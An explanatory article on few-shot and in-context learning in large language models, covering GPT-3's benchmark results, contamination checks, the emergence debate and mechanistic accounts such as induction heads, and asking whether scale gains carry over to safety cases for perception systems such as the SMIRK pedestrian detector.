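# Few-shot learning in large language models, and whether gains from scale carry over to safety-critical perception

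## Few-shot learning, perception and safety cases

Few-shot learning means getting a machine-learning model to perform a task from a handful of examples. With large language models, a user writes a few worked examples into the prompt (the model's input text), and the model continues the pattern. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) brought this form of few-shot learning to wide attention in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 language model and reported that bigger models made better use of the examples.

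The field of safety-critical perception covers machines that interpret sensor data in situations where a mistake can injure someone, such as a car that has to detect pedestrians or an aircraft that has to find a runway. Developers have to show, usually to an outside assessor, that these machines are acceptably safe.

Few-shot learning is relevant to safety-critical perception because the approach behind GPT-3 (training one large model once on a large, varied dataset, then using it for many tasks) has spread from text to images. It is an open question whether the gains it brought in language carry over to what a safety engineer has to show.

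### Pretraining, scale and the prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Pretraining, the first and general stage of training, repeats this exercise over a very large body of text. The model assigns its probabilities, the training software compares them with the token that actually follows, and it then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, or weights) so that this token would have received a higher probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training lowers the quantity

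$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to what the text really contains. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers, and that is why the body of text can be so large. To write, the software picks a next token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

"Scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. A claim that scale helps is hard to judge without knowing which of these grew. Brown and colleagues describe their method as a fairly direct scaling-up of an earlier one, with a larger model, a larger and more varied set of training text, and longer training. They trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, to compare sizes.

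A pretrained model can do a specific job in several ways. Before GPT-3 the usual one was fine-tuning: a developer collects labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and trains the model further on them, which changes its weights. In few-shot use the weights stay as they are and the examples go into the prompt. A short prompt of this kind could look like this:

```
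Translate English to French.
bread => pain
river => rivière
window =>
```

The top line is an instruction, and the two complete pairs are demonstrations, which are worked examples with an input and an answer. The model continues the text after the last arrow, ideally with "fenêtre". Without the demonstrations, the prompt would be zero-shot. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once, which in practice left room for 10 to 100 demonstrations.

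In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or demonstrations in the prompt, with no change to the weights. This definition doesn't require the model to learn anything new. Brown and colleagues say in a footnote that their terms leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also gives a reason beyond convenience to avoid fine-tuning. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental regularities in that dataset, and its benchmark score then exaggerates how well it does the underlying task. This concern applies to images at least as much as to text.

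### A pedestrian detector that can brake the car

A perception function is the part of a system that turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian ahead". *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), a survey from the self-driving company Zoox, lists the typical tasks as detecting objects, assigning each region of an image to a category (segmentation), and tracking objects over time. Engineers have traditionally trained a separate network for each task on carefully annotated images. These networks perform well in controlled conditions but markedly worse on rare events and under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data.

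Sathyam and Li survey foundation models, which are large pretrained models meant to serve many tasks, as a remedy. GPT-3 is a foundation model for text. A vision-language model is another kind, which takes images and text and answers in text, so it can accept a question about a street scene. The hope is that broad pretraining covers more of the rare cases, but these models need much more computation, which matters in a car that has to react immediately.

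A camera-based pedestrian detector that can trigger emergency braking is a good test case for that hope. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents such a system, a driver aid named SMIRK built in an industrial driving simulator. The team released the complete system with the argument for its safety, and says nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle. When radar picks up an object ahead, software computes the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the current camera image goes to the detector, a neural network that draws a box around anything it classes as a pedestrian and attaches a confidence score. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a few simple rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes as hard as it can.

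The detector's developers trained it from scratch on simulated images of pedestrians. It has about 7.5 million parameters, and GPT-3 has roughly 23,000 times as many. Few modern neural networks are less like a foundation model. This makes the detector a useful baseline, because the same requirements would apply to a large pretrained model used in its place.

Those duties follow from two hazards. The system can miss a pedestrian, which may well kill someone, although the driver still has a chance to brake. It can also brake for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which can kill too, and the driver can do almost nothing to prevent it. Measures against one hazard tend to increase the other, so a change that is more cautious about one may be less cautious about the other. On about 158,000 images within 80 metres that the developers had kept out of training, adding the resemblance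 check cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The system still met its targets.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and the operational design domain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a relevant fact. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It is easy to neglect, but a test result supports very little without an explanation of why the test conditions resemble those on the road.

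The top claim for SMIRK is that the car brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which covers both missed pedestrians and ghost braking. Borg and colleagues turn this claim into testable requirements, including that the detector must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, must miss the pedestrian no more than once. The 7% miss rate is less alarming than it sounds because it counts single images, and ten arrive every second. The origin of such thresholds is more troubling. The team took its headline accuracy target of 93% from a worked example in the guidance it followed, then checked in simulation that the target was adequate. Its stated rationale does not start from a tolerable number of accidents.

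The "stated environment" in the definition is called the operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of conditions in which the makers intend a system to work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026), a study with several authors from Volkswagen, sorts these conditions into stationary elements such as road type and signs, transient ones such as weather and light, and moving ones such as pedestrians. Outside its ODD, an automated driving system should not start, or should fall back on something safe such as a controlled stop, so some component has to detect when the conditions no longer hold. A runtime monitor, such as SMIRK's simple resemblance check, watches another component during operation and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong.

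SMIRK's own ODD covers only a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The designers considered only upright pedestrians, so they did not set out to detect a person lying in the road. Even for this narrow domain, the safety case needed 34 separate documents and other items of evidence.

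Large pretrained models make safety cases harder to build, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Lee and colleagues point out that classical safety cases assume engineers built the product to a specification and can predict its behaviour from its parts. A model trained by next-token prediction has no full specification of its behaviour, and its makers find out what it can do by trying it. If the model belongs to another company, that company may update it after the assessment, so that the version in use is no longer the one that was assessed.

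### Two senses of "certified"

The word "certified" causes real confusion between the two fields, because machine-learning researchers and regulators use it for unrelated things.

In machine learning it usually refers to a proof about a network. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that the model's answer stays the same under any alteration of the input up to a stated size. For a network $f$, an image $x$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the guarantee reads

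$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $\lVert x' - x \rVert$ measures how far the altered image is from the original, for instance by the largest change to any pixel. The guarantee holds for that image and that kind of change. It does not establish that the original answer was right, and it has no bearing on fog if fog alters the picture by more than $\varepsilon$.

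For regulators, certification means that an authority or assessor approves a product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), for example, sets out how fully automated vehicles obtain type-approval for their driving systems. A United Nations forum adopted worldwide rules for such vehicles in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human; these methods do not include proving a theorem about a neural network.

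A car can be approved without any proof about its networks, and a network that has a proof may still have no prospect of approval. SMIRK has neither a proof nor approval. Its developers relied on testing because they judged it much more mature than formal proof for networks of this type, and its safety case received academic peer review.

### What would have to carry over

A capability result, the kind of result that made GPT-3 famous, is normally an average score on a test set. For $n$ test items with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, it is

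$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A safety case needs a statement of another type, namely that the rate of harmful failures inside the ODD, per hour of driving for instance, lies below a stated limit. The transfer question is whether the growth in scale that raises $A$ also helps to establish that bound.

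SMIRK shows that even in a toy world, a detector's misses can be concentrated in one situation despite a high overall detection rate. On one test set the detector found 99.86% of the pedestrians. In 778 of the roughly 139,500 images, the pedestrian was touching the edge of the frame, typically on the way in or out of view, and there the detector found only about 78%. These images made up 0.6% of the set but accounted for 169 of the 191 misses, and a person stepping in from the side is an ordinary event for an emergency brake. Had the misses fallen at random, the detector would have missed one image in about 700, or one in 70 seconds of continuous view, and found the pedestrian in the next image a tenth of a second later.

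Detection scores also don't always match harm on the road. Some of SMIRK's "false detections" were badly fitting boxes around real pedestrians, for whom braking would have been correct. The system detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated pedestrian scenarios, but still hit the pedestrian in two of them because there was too little road left. Failures also count against the requirements only if they fall within the ODD. The training images contained no children, and the full recognition component found only 76% of children more than 80 metres away, but no requirement failed because that distance is outside the ODD.

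Ünal and colleagues write that wide adoption of autonomous systems now depends less on capability than on verifiable safety. Tellingly, they tested vision-language models on road markings, signs and weather, and left pedestrians out, partly because specialised detectors already handle them well. Between a better average score and a usable safety case there are at least six links, and good news on one of them does not settle the next:

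- Does the model use the image? A vision-language model can often answer from its language prior, meaning what it would reply from the wording and its training alone, and a correct answer reached that way is no evidence of perception.
- Does accuracy survive natural change, such as dusk, snow, a new camera or an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian?
- Does it survive hostile change? An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model errs. The safety process behind SMIRK excludes deliberate attacks from its scope, so its safety case does not address them.
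- Can anyone prove useful bounds on the behaviour of the network, and does that get easier or harder as networks grow?
- How low is the rate of harmful failures, and how much testing would it take to show this with reasonable confidence?
- Which of these results will an assessor accept as evidence, particularly for a model whose training data and later updates are in another company's hands?

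## What the GPT-3 experiment measured

The GPT-3 experiment compared eight language models that differed in size and little else. Brown and colleagues trained each on 300 billion tokens, so the comparison tests the effect of adding parameters, and the computation that grows with them, but not the effect of adding training data. The sizes were also unevenly spaced. The second-largest model had 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3.

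The researchers tested every model on each task zero-shot (with no demonstrations), one-shot (with one) and few-shot (with as many as worked best). They typically drew the demonstrations at random from the task's own training set. On multiple-choice tasks, they computed the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the prompt and took the most probable option as the answer. Where a benchmark had spare labelled questions, they used these to choose the number of demonstrations before the final test, so a strict count of the examples behind a few-shot score would include those questions too.

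### Scores with and without demonstrations

The table gives GPT-3's results on six benchmarks, next to those of the best earlier system that the researchers cite. F1 is a score out of 100 that gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
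| CoQA (conversation about a passage, F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, from memory) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (facts, from memory) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| QuAC (dialogue about a text, F1) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE-h (high-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

The TriviaQA result was probably the most striking, because the earlier system had been fine-tuned for such questions and could look things up in 21 million documents. The demonstrations raised GPT-3's score by only 3.5 points on CoQA but nearly tripled it on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unusual for the model and that the demonstrations helped it adapt.

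LAMBADA shows more clearly what demonstrations can do. The right answer is always a single word that ends the passage, but without examples the prompt doesn't indicate this, so a language model also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. Adding a few fill-in-the-blank examples, which make the rule clear, raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's from 42.7% to 22.0%.

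The same tendency appears in the aggregate over 42 benchmarks, the experiment's best-known result. Zero-shot accuracy rises steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rises faster. Brown and colleagues read this as evidence that larger models are better at in-context learning. They also warn that the aggregate is not a rigorous benchmark in itself. It mixes tasks on which guessing earns very different scores.

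### Tasks on which GPT-3 failed

GPT-3 did poorly on some tasks, which the aggregate score doesn't show. It was about 43 points behind the best fine-tuned system on RACE-h and about 30 points behind on QuAC, and demonstrations barely helped. ANLI is a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing gets about 33%. In one set of few-shot runs, GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on its three rounds, and all the smaller models were close to chance. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, while guessing gets 50%. None of the other phrasings the researchers tried worked well.

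Several of these tasks involve comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design might cause this weakness, since GPT-3 processes text in one direction and can't reprocess the first sentence using information from the second. If so, more parameters might not fix it. A user who knew only the average score would not have predicted chance-level performance on a question as simple as WiC's.

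### Test questions in the training data

Most of GPT-3's training text came from the web, and so did material in many of the benchmarks. If the training text included a test question and its answer, a problem called contamination, the model might answer correctly from memory rather than skill. The researchers tried to delete such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in. Training the model again would have cost too much, so they measured afterwards how the remaining overlaps affected the results.

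*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes a check for overlap between the benchmarks and GPT-3's training data. Software flagged a test item if it shared a run of words, 8 to 13 long for most benchmarks, with any training document. The researchers then recalculated the score on the unflagged, "clean" items. A lower clean score would suggest that memorised answers had inflated the original one. The software flagged more than half of the items on a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. The LAMBADA score went from 86.4% to 86.0%, even though about 43% of its items overlapped with the training text.

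Brown and colleagues marked two results with an asterisk because GPT-3 scored lower on the clean items. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.3%. A model one twenty-fifth the size showed a similar fall despite having much less capacity to memorise, so the flagged questions may have been easier, though the researchers say they can't prove this. On Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, 132 of the 273 items were in the training data, and the clean score was 2.6% lower. The researchers dropped several other benchmarks because the training data contained almost all of their items.

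This check has limits. On QuAC the software flagged 7,315 of 7,353 questions, and the remaining 38 are too few to conclude much from. The overlaps that the researchers inspected by hand contained the source passages but not the questions and answers, which is reassuring. Clean items may also be easier than the rest by just enough to offset the effect of memorisation on the scores. Brown and colleagues consider this unlikely because so many of the score differences were close to zero. The search also misses reworded or translated questions because it looks for identical runs of words.

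Contamination probably doesn't explain the main result, but OpenAI needed access to the full training set to find that out. SMIRK's developers made their own images and didn't have this problem. A carmaker that buys a large pretrained model may be unable to run even OpenAI's imperfect check.

### Learning a task or recognising it

If a test item is absent from the training data, the model can't have memorised it, but it may still have seen the task before. Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum from recognising a familiar task in a new format to learning a skill entirely from the prompt, and think that GPT-3's position on it varies by task. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to learn a language.

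"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also includes artificial tasks designed to test whether GPT-3 could learn something new from demonstrations in its prompt. One presents a word with a random symbol or space between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asks for the original. GPT-3 solved 8.3% of these without demonstrations, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. The researchers say this suggests the model learns the task at the time of use, because it can rarely do the task unaided and such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web, though they couldn't confirm this with certainty. Demonstrations didn't help this much on every task. Even with 100, GPT-3 restored fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards.

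### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Arithmetic accuracy jumped between the 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3, even though the loss, the quantity that pretraining lowers, had improved smoothly with computation across all the models. The smaller model solved two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time and every other type of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80.2% on three-digit addition and 94.2% on three-digit subtraction. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since a search of the training data found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems.

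Wei and colleagues named such jumps "emergent abilities" in 2022. *Emergence* (2025) quotes a definition under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For few-shot prompting, this means that models perform at chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. If abilities do appear this way, researchers can't use tests on small models to predict what a larger one will do.

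Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps may be a product of the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument: measures such as exact match show sharp jumps, while the probabilities that the model gives to individual tokens improve smoothly and predictably. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer has $n$ symbols and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

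$$P(\text{whole answer correct}) = p^{\,n}$$

For a five-symbol answer, raising the chance $p$ of getting each symbol right from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the exact-match score from 3% to 17% to 59%. GPT-3's arithmetic tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer, so this effect could explain at least part of the jump. The large gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters would also make any steep curve look like a step.

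*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a reply by Du and colleagues, who relate abilities to pretraining loss instead of model size. They find that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains under continuous measures. But loss isn't a dependable guide either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on later tasks under distribution shift. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports a third position, that most of these abilities reflect a predictable improvement in using examples from the prompt, together with later training to follow instructions.

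The scoring argument seems right about many of the published curves, but its proponents' word "mirage" overstates what it shows. A model that gets most digits right is of little use to someone who needs the whole sum to be correct, so for that person the jump is real. Tracking the underlying quantity that improves smoothly does give a better chance of predicting the jump. Safety requirements are often all-or-nothing, such as SMIRK's limit of one missed image in a run of five, and a gradual improvement in a detector could take it abruptly from failing such a requirement to passing it.

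### Few-shot prompting since 2020

GPT-3 accepted at most 2,048 tokens, but by 2025 some models accepted several million, according to *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That leaves room for hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and these many-shot prompts often beat few-shot ones. According to the overview in *AdapShot* (2026), the gains continue longest on tasks with many possible labels, but some models get worse from about 16,000 tokens on tasks that require using all the demonstrations together. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) also notes that the longest prompt may not give the best result. Long prompts also take a lot of computation, so practitioners often pick one random set of demonstrations and reuse the stored computation for every question.

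Ordinary users mostly no longer need to provide demonstrations. Developers now usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with good responses. If a model reliably follows an instruction like "translate this into French", the user doesn't need to show the task through examples.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested how much demonstrations still help such models in mathematics. The demonstrations contained worked solutions, and every prompt, including the zero-shot ones, asked for step-by-step reasoning. An apparent gain from demonstrations on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, came from the scoring software. It took the last number in the output as the answer, while models without demonstrations tended to put their answer in a box, as the prompt had told them to. Once the researchers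 corrected this, strong models did about as well or better without demonstrations. Replacing half of the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" made little difference to the largest model they tested this way, which had 72 billion parameters. Weaker and older models did improve with intact worked solutions.

Demonstrations can lower the accuracy of reasoning models. Developers train these models, often by reinforcement learning (which rewards correct results), to write out their working at length before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five of them high-quality solutions to closely related problems. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Accuracy fell less on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by 4 to 8% with three demonstrations. In one case,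 the demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of around 18, and the model wrongly applied this step to a divisibility problem with the same digits. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek tests its reasoning models without demonstrations, and OpenAI advises against including worked reasoning in prompts for its own reasoning models.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), by contrast, reports that a single demonstration gave several DeepSeek reasoning models their best results on the 2024 AIME, with a relative improvement of 467% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Further demonstrations rarely helped. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, that version must have scored below 18% without the demonstration, which is low enough to suspect a problem with answer format like the one Cheng and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues' models had at most 32 billion parameters,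 so their percentages may not apply to the largest current systems.

Recent work suggests that the content of the demonstrations matters more than their number. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, compared prompts with three demonstrations to prompts with none. The demonstrations lowered scores in mathematics and science, probably because they gave answers without working and led the models to do the same, but they helped most models with question answering and summaries. Developers still use demonstrations to test base models, which have had no instruction tuning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked examples generally raised scores on standard reasoning benchmarks. Its developers leave demonstrations out for harder problems because demonstrations can limit how long the model reasons.

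Demonstrations remain essential when they contain information that the model can't get elsewhere. In most of the tests in *Learning how to Forget* (2026), they only show the model what format to use. But three of its datasets replace category names with arbitrary numbers, so the model has to work out from the examples in the prompt that "7" stands for a particular kind of question.

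## How a language model uses examples in its prompt

Given a few examples in its prompt, a model can use "7" as the label for a kind of question, even though that use wasn't in its training data and its weights don't change. To explain this, some researchers work out what an ideal predictor would infer from the examples, while others trace which parts of the network carry information from the examples to the answer.

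### An average over candidate tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) attributes a model's ability to use examples in its prompt to the structure of its pretraining text. Most documents stick to one subject and form. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model can only predict the next word well if it infers from the opening what sort of document it is reading. It can make the same inference from a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the text most likely pairs names with nationalities, so "Marie Curie was" should continue with "Polish".

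On this account the model's answer is an average over candidate tasks, in which tasks that fit the prompt better count for more. Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the new input, $y$ for a possible answer and $\theta$ for a candidate task. For a finite list of tasks,

$$p(y \mid S, x) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid S, x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid S, x), \qquad p(\theta \mid S, x) \propto p(S, x \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)$$

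The prior $p(\theta)$ is how common the task was in pretraining, and $p(S, x \mid \theta)$ is how probable the prompt would be if $\theta$ were the task.

Suppose there are only two possible tasks for labelling film reviews. Under the usual task, a favourable review is labelled "positive" 90% of the time and "negative" 10% of the time, and these percentages are reversed for an unfavourable review. The flipped task swaps the labels. The usual task has a prior probability of 0.9 and the flipped task 0.1. Each demonstration with a flipped label is nine times as likely under the flipped task as under the usual one. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the usual task, are even after one such demonstration, and are 9 to 1 in favour of the flipped task after two.

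| Flipped demonstrations | Weight of the flipped task | Probability of "negative" for a new favourable review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

A task with a prior of zero never gains weight, because each demonstration only multiplies the zero. Xie and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the right task is among the candidates and that the prior gives every candidate a nonzero probability. In-context learning then means selecting a task from the candidates. How restrictive that is depends on how broad the set is. If it includes every way of attaching arbitrary labels to familiar categories, selection also covers the "7" example.

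Xie and colleagues prove that, as demonstrations accumulate, the model's answer converges on the best possible one, provided the tasks are distinct enough. After $n$ demonstrations, the weight of a wrong task relative to the right one changes by a factor of $e^{n r}$, where $r$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. In the film example $r$ is $-\ln 9$, or about $-2.2$, so the wrong task's relative weight falls quickly. The proof is difficult because prompts don't look like pretraining documents; no ordinary biography goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each demonstration therefore has to supply more evidence about the task than this unnatural format takes away. Longer demonstrations help because the inputs, like the labels, are evidence about the task.

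To test the theory, the researchers generated artificial text with hidden topics of this kind and trained small networks on it. The networks learned in context, and this depended on the hidden topics. But larger networks did better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory doesn't explain. The order of the examples also affected accuracy, whereas order makes no difference in the film calculation because the factors of nine multiply to the same result either way. The theory also assumes a model that fits its pretraining text perfectly, and it doesn't explain how a real network would carry out the calculation.

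### Induction heads

GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the prompt and updates these vectors layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. It turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, then copies in the weighted average of the tokens' values. Other components, called MLPs, process each token's vector separately.

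An induction head completes repeated sequences. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers do this together. The first copies into each token the identity of the token before it, so "sat" now carries the information that it came after "cat". At the second "cat", the other head finds the token with that information, "sat", and copies it. One layer would not be enough because "sat" and the second "cat" have nothing in common until the first head has acted (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*). The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

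Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. The heads formed during a short early phase, when the models also gained most of their in-context ability, and changes to the architecture that shifted the heads' formation also shifted that gain. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and the researchers call their case preliminary and indirect. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is broader than few-shot learning, so their explanation may not apply to GPT-3's benchmark scores.

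Experiments on very small networks support the basic mechanism. The network in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) at first learned only to pick at random between the two labels in its prompt, then its accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. Removing the first-layer heads' direct connection to the output, while leaving the two-step circuit intact, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. In a simplified transformer, Muşat and colleagues found that the training time needed for an induction head to appear grows with the square of the prompt length.

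Literal copying can't label a sentence that hasn't already appeared in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads also do a looser form of copying, which matches similar tokens instead of identical ones, and they observed some heads doing this more abstract matching.

### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reports that a model often compresses its demonstrations into a single vector that summarizes the task. The model can produce the answer from that vector and the new input alone.

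Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to a small number of attention heads. When they inserted it into a prompt without demonstrations, or into ordinary prose, the model still carried out the task. To some extent, they could add two vectors together to get one that triggered a more complex task. The vectors often contained information about the kind of answer required, but this information alone was not enough to reconstruct them.

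*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the mechanism behind task vectors as still poorly understood, but conjectures that the network builds each one as a weighted sum of the demonstrations. It also notes that task vectors work in models that process images.

If the task is familiar, such as naming capital cities, a vector may only need to identify an ability already in the weights. With arbitrary labels, the model also has to track which label goes with which kind of input.

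### A circuit for arbitrary labels

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, trace this bookkeeping from the demonstrations to the answer. Their models label short sentences using two arbitrary words, as in this prompt:

```
The train was late and the seats were torn -> bar
We laughed all the way through dinner -> foo
My new boots fell apart in a week -> bar
The garden looked lovely this morning -> foo
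Nobody answered when I called for help ->
```

The answer should be "bar". Pretraining taught the model to tell pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones, but not that "bar" goes with the unpleasant ones. The details below are for Qwen3-4B, the 36-layer model that Gao and Gao studied most closely.

About twenty attention heads in the middle layers, called writers, connect each label to its sentence. They attend from the label token to the words before it and write the sentence's class, here pleasant or unpleasant, into the label token's vector. The vector then holds both the label and the sentence's class, so later heads can search for the class and copy the label.

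At the last arrow, the model classifies the new sentence, with two heads doing much of the computation. About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, then compare that class with the classes stored at the label tokens and copy the labels that match. A reader is in effect an induction head that matches on class instead of exact words. Other heads in the last six layers, along with some MLPs, turn part of what the readers collect into next-token probabilities, and the rest reaches the output directly.

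Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that always copied a label would usually be wrong. Early in the network, sixteen attention heads detect whether any label has appeared twice, and their output feeds a signal that controls whether the model reads labels from the examples. The model found the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

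The gate depends on the fact that attention weights have to add up to one. A reader with nothing to copy puts its attention on the first token of the prompt, which is known as the attention sink. According to Gao and Gao, the share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels is, in simplified notation,

$$\text{share} = \frac{k\,e^{a}}{e^{s} + c + u + k\,e^{a}}$$

where $k$ labels in the prompt match and $u$ don't, $a$ is the score of a matching label, $s$ the score of the first token, and $c$ the contribution of all other tokens. Labels that don't match have a score of zero, so each adds 1 to the denominator. With two matching labels and two others, and with invented values of $a = 2$, $s = 5$ and $c = 0$, the reader gives the matching labels 9% of its attention. If the gate lowers the sink's score by 3, the share rises to 61%. The drops that Gao and Gao measured in three prominent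 readers, relative to the score of the matching labels, were between 1.75 and 3.65.

The readers also favour labels near the end of the prompt. About two dozen heads, the brakes, counteract this by making the model less likely to predict the most recent label.

Gao and Gao suggest that models develop a gate because repeated labels indicate that the prompt contains a consistent rule. They tested this by training very small transformers from scratch. No gate formed when looking up a label always gave the right answer. When the training data made lookup useless on prompts without repeated labels, a gate formed in all four networks that learned the task.

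### Patching, ablation and their controls

Attention patterns alone don't show that a head affects the answer, so Gao and Gao intervened in the network. They measured the effect on the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in only one place, such as the sentence in one demonstration. They copy selected internal values from one run into the other and measure how much of the difference in the answer this reproduces. In ablation, they remove an attention head's contribution, in this case by replacing its output with its average over many prompts. For each group of heads, Gao and Gao repeated the test with random heads from the same layers. They chose the groups using one set of prompts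 and confirmed them on a new set.

| Intervention in Qwen3-4B | Change in margin (nats) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one demonstration's sentence with one of the other class (six demonstrations) | −2.87 | +0.08 with a different sentence of the same class |
| Patch the two query heads from a prompt whose new sentence is of the other class | −0.53, out of −1.33 for the full change | under 0.05 with two random heads |
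| Ablate 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 with 20 random heads |
| Ablate 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 with 24 random heads |

Ablating the readers causes a loss about as large as the model's average margin on twelve-demonstration prompts, which is 0.68 nats. Each reader has only a small effect on its own, the largest being 0.09.

Patching also separates the label from the sentence information stored at a label token. When the researchers swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect. When they changed a sentence but kept its label, the change reached the eight most selective readers through the keys (−0.55) and hardly at all through the values (+0.10).

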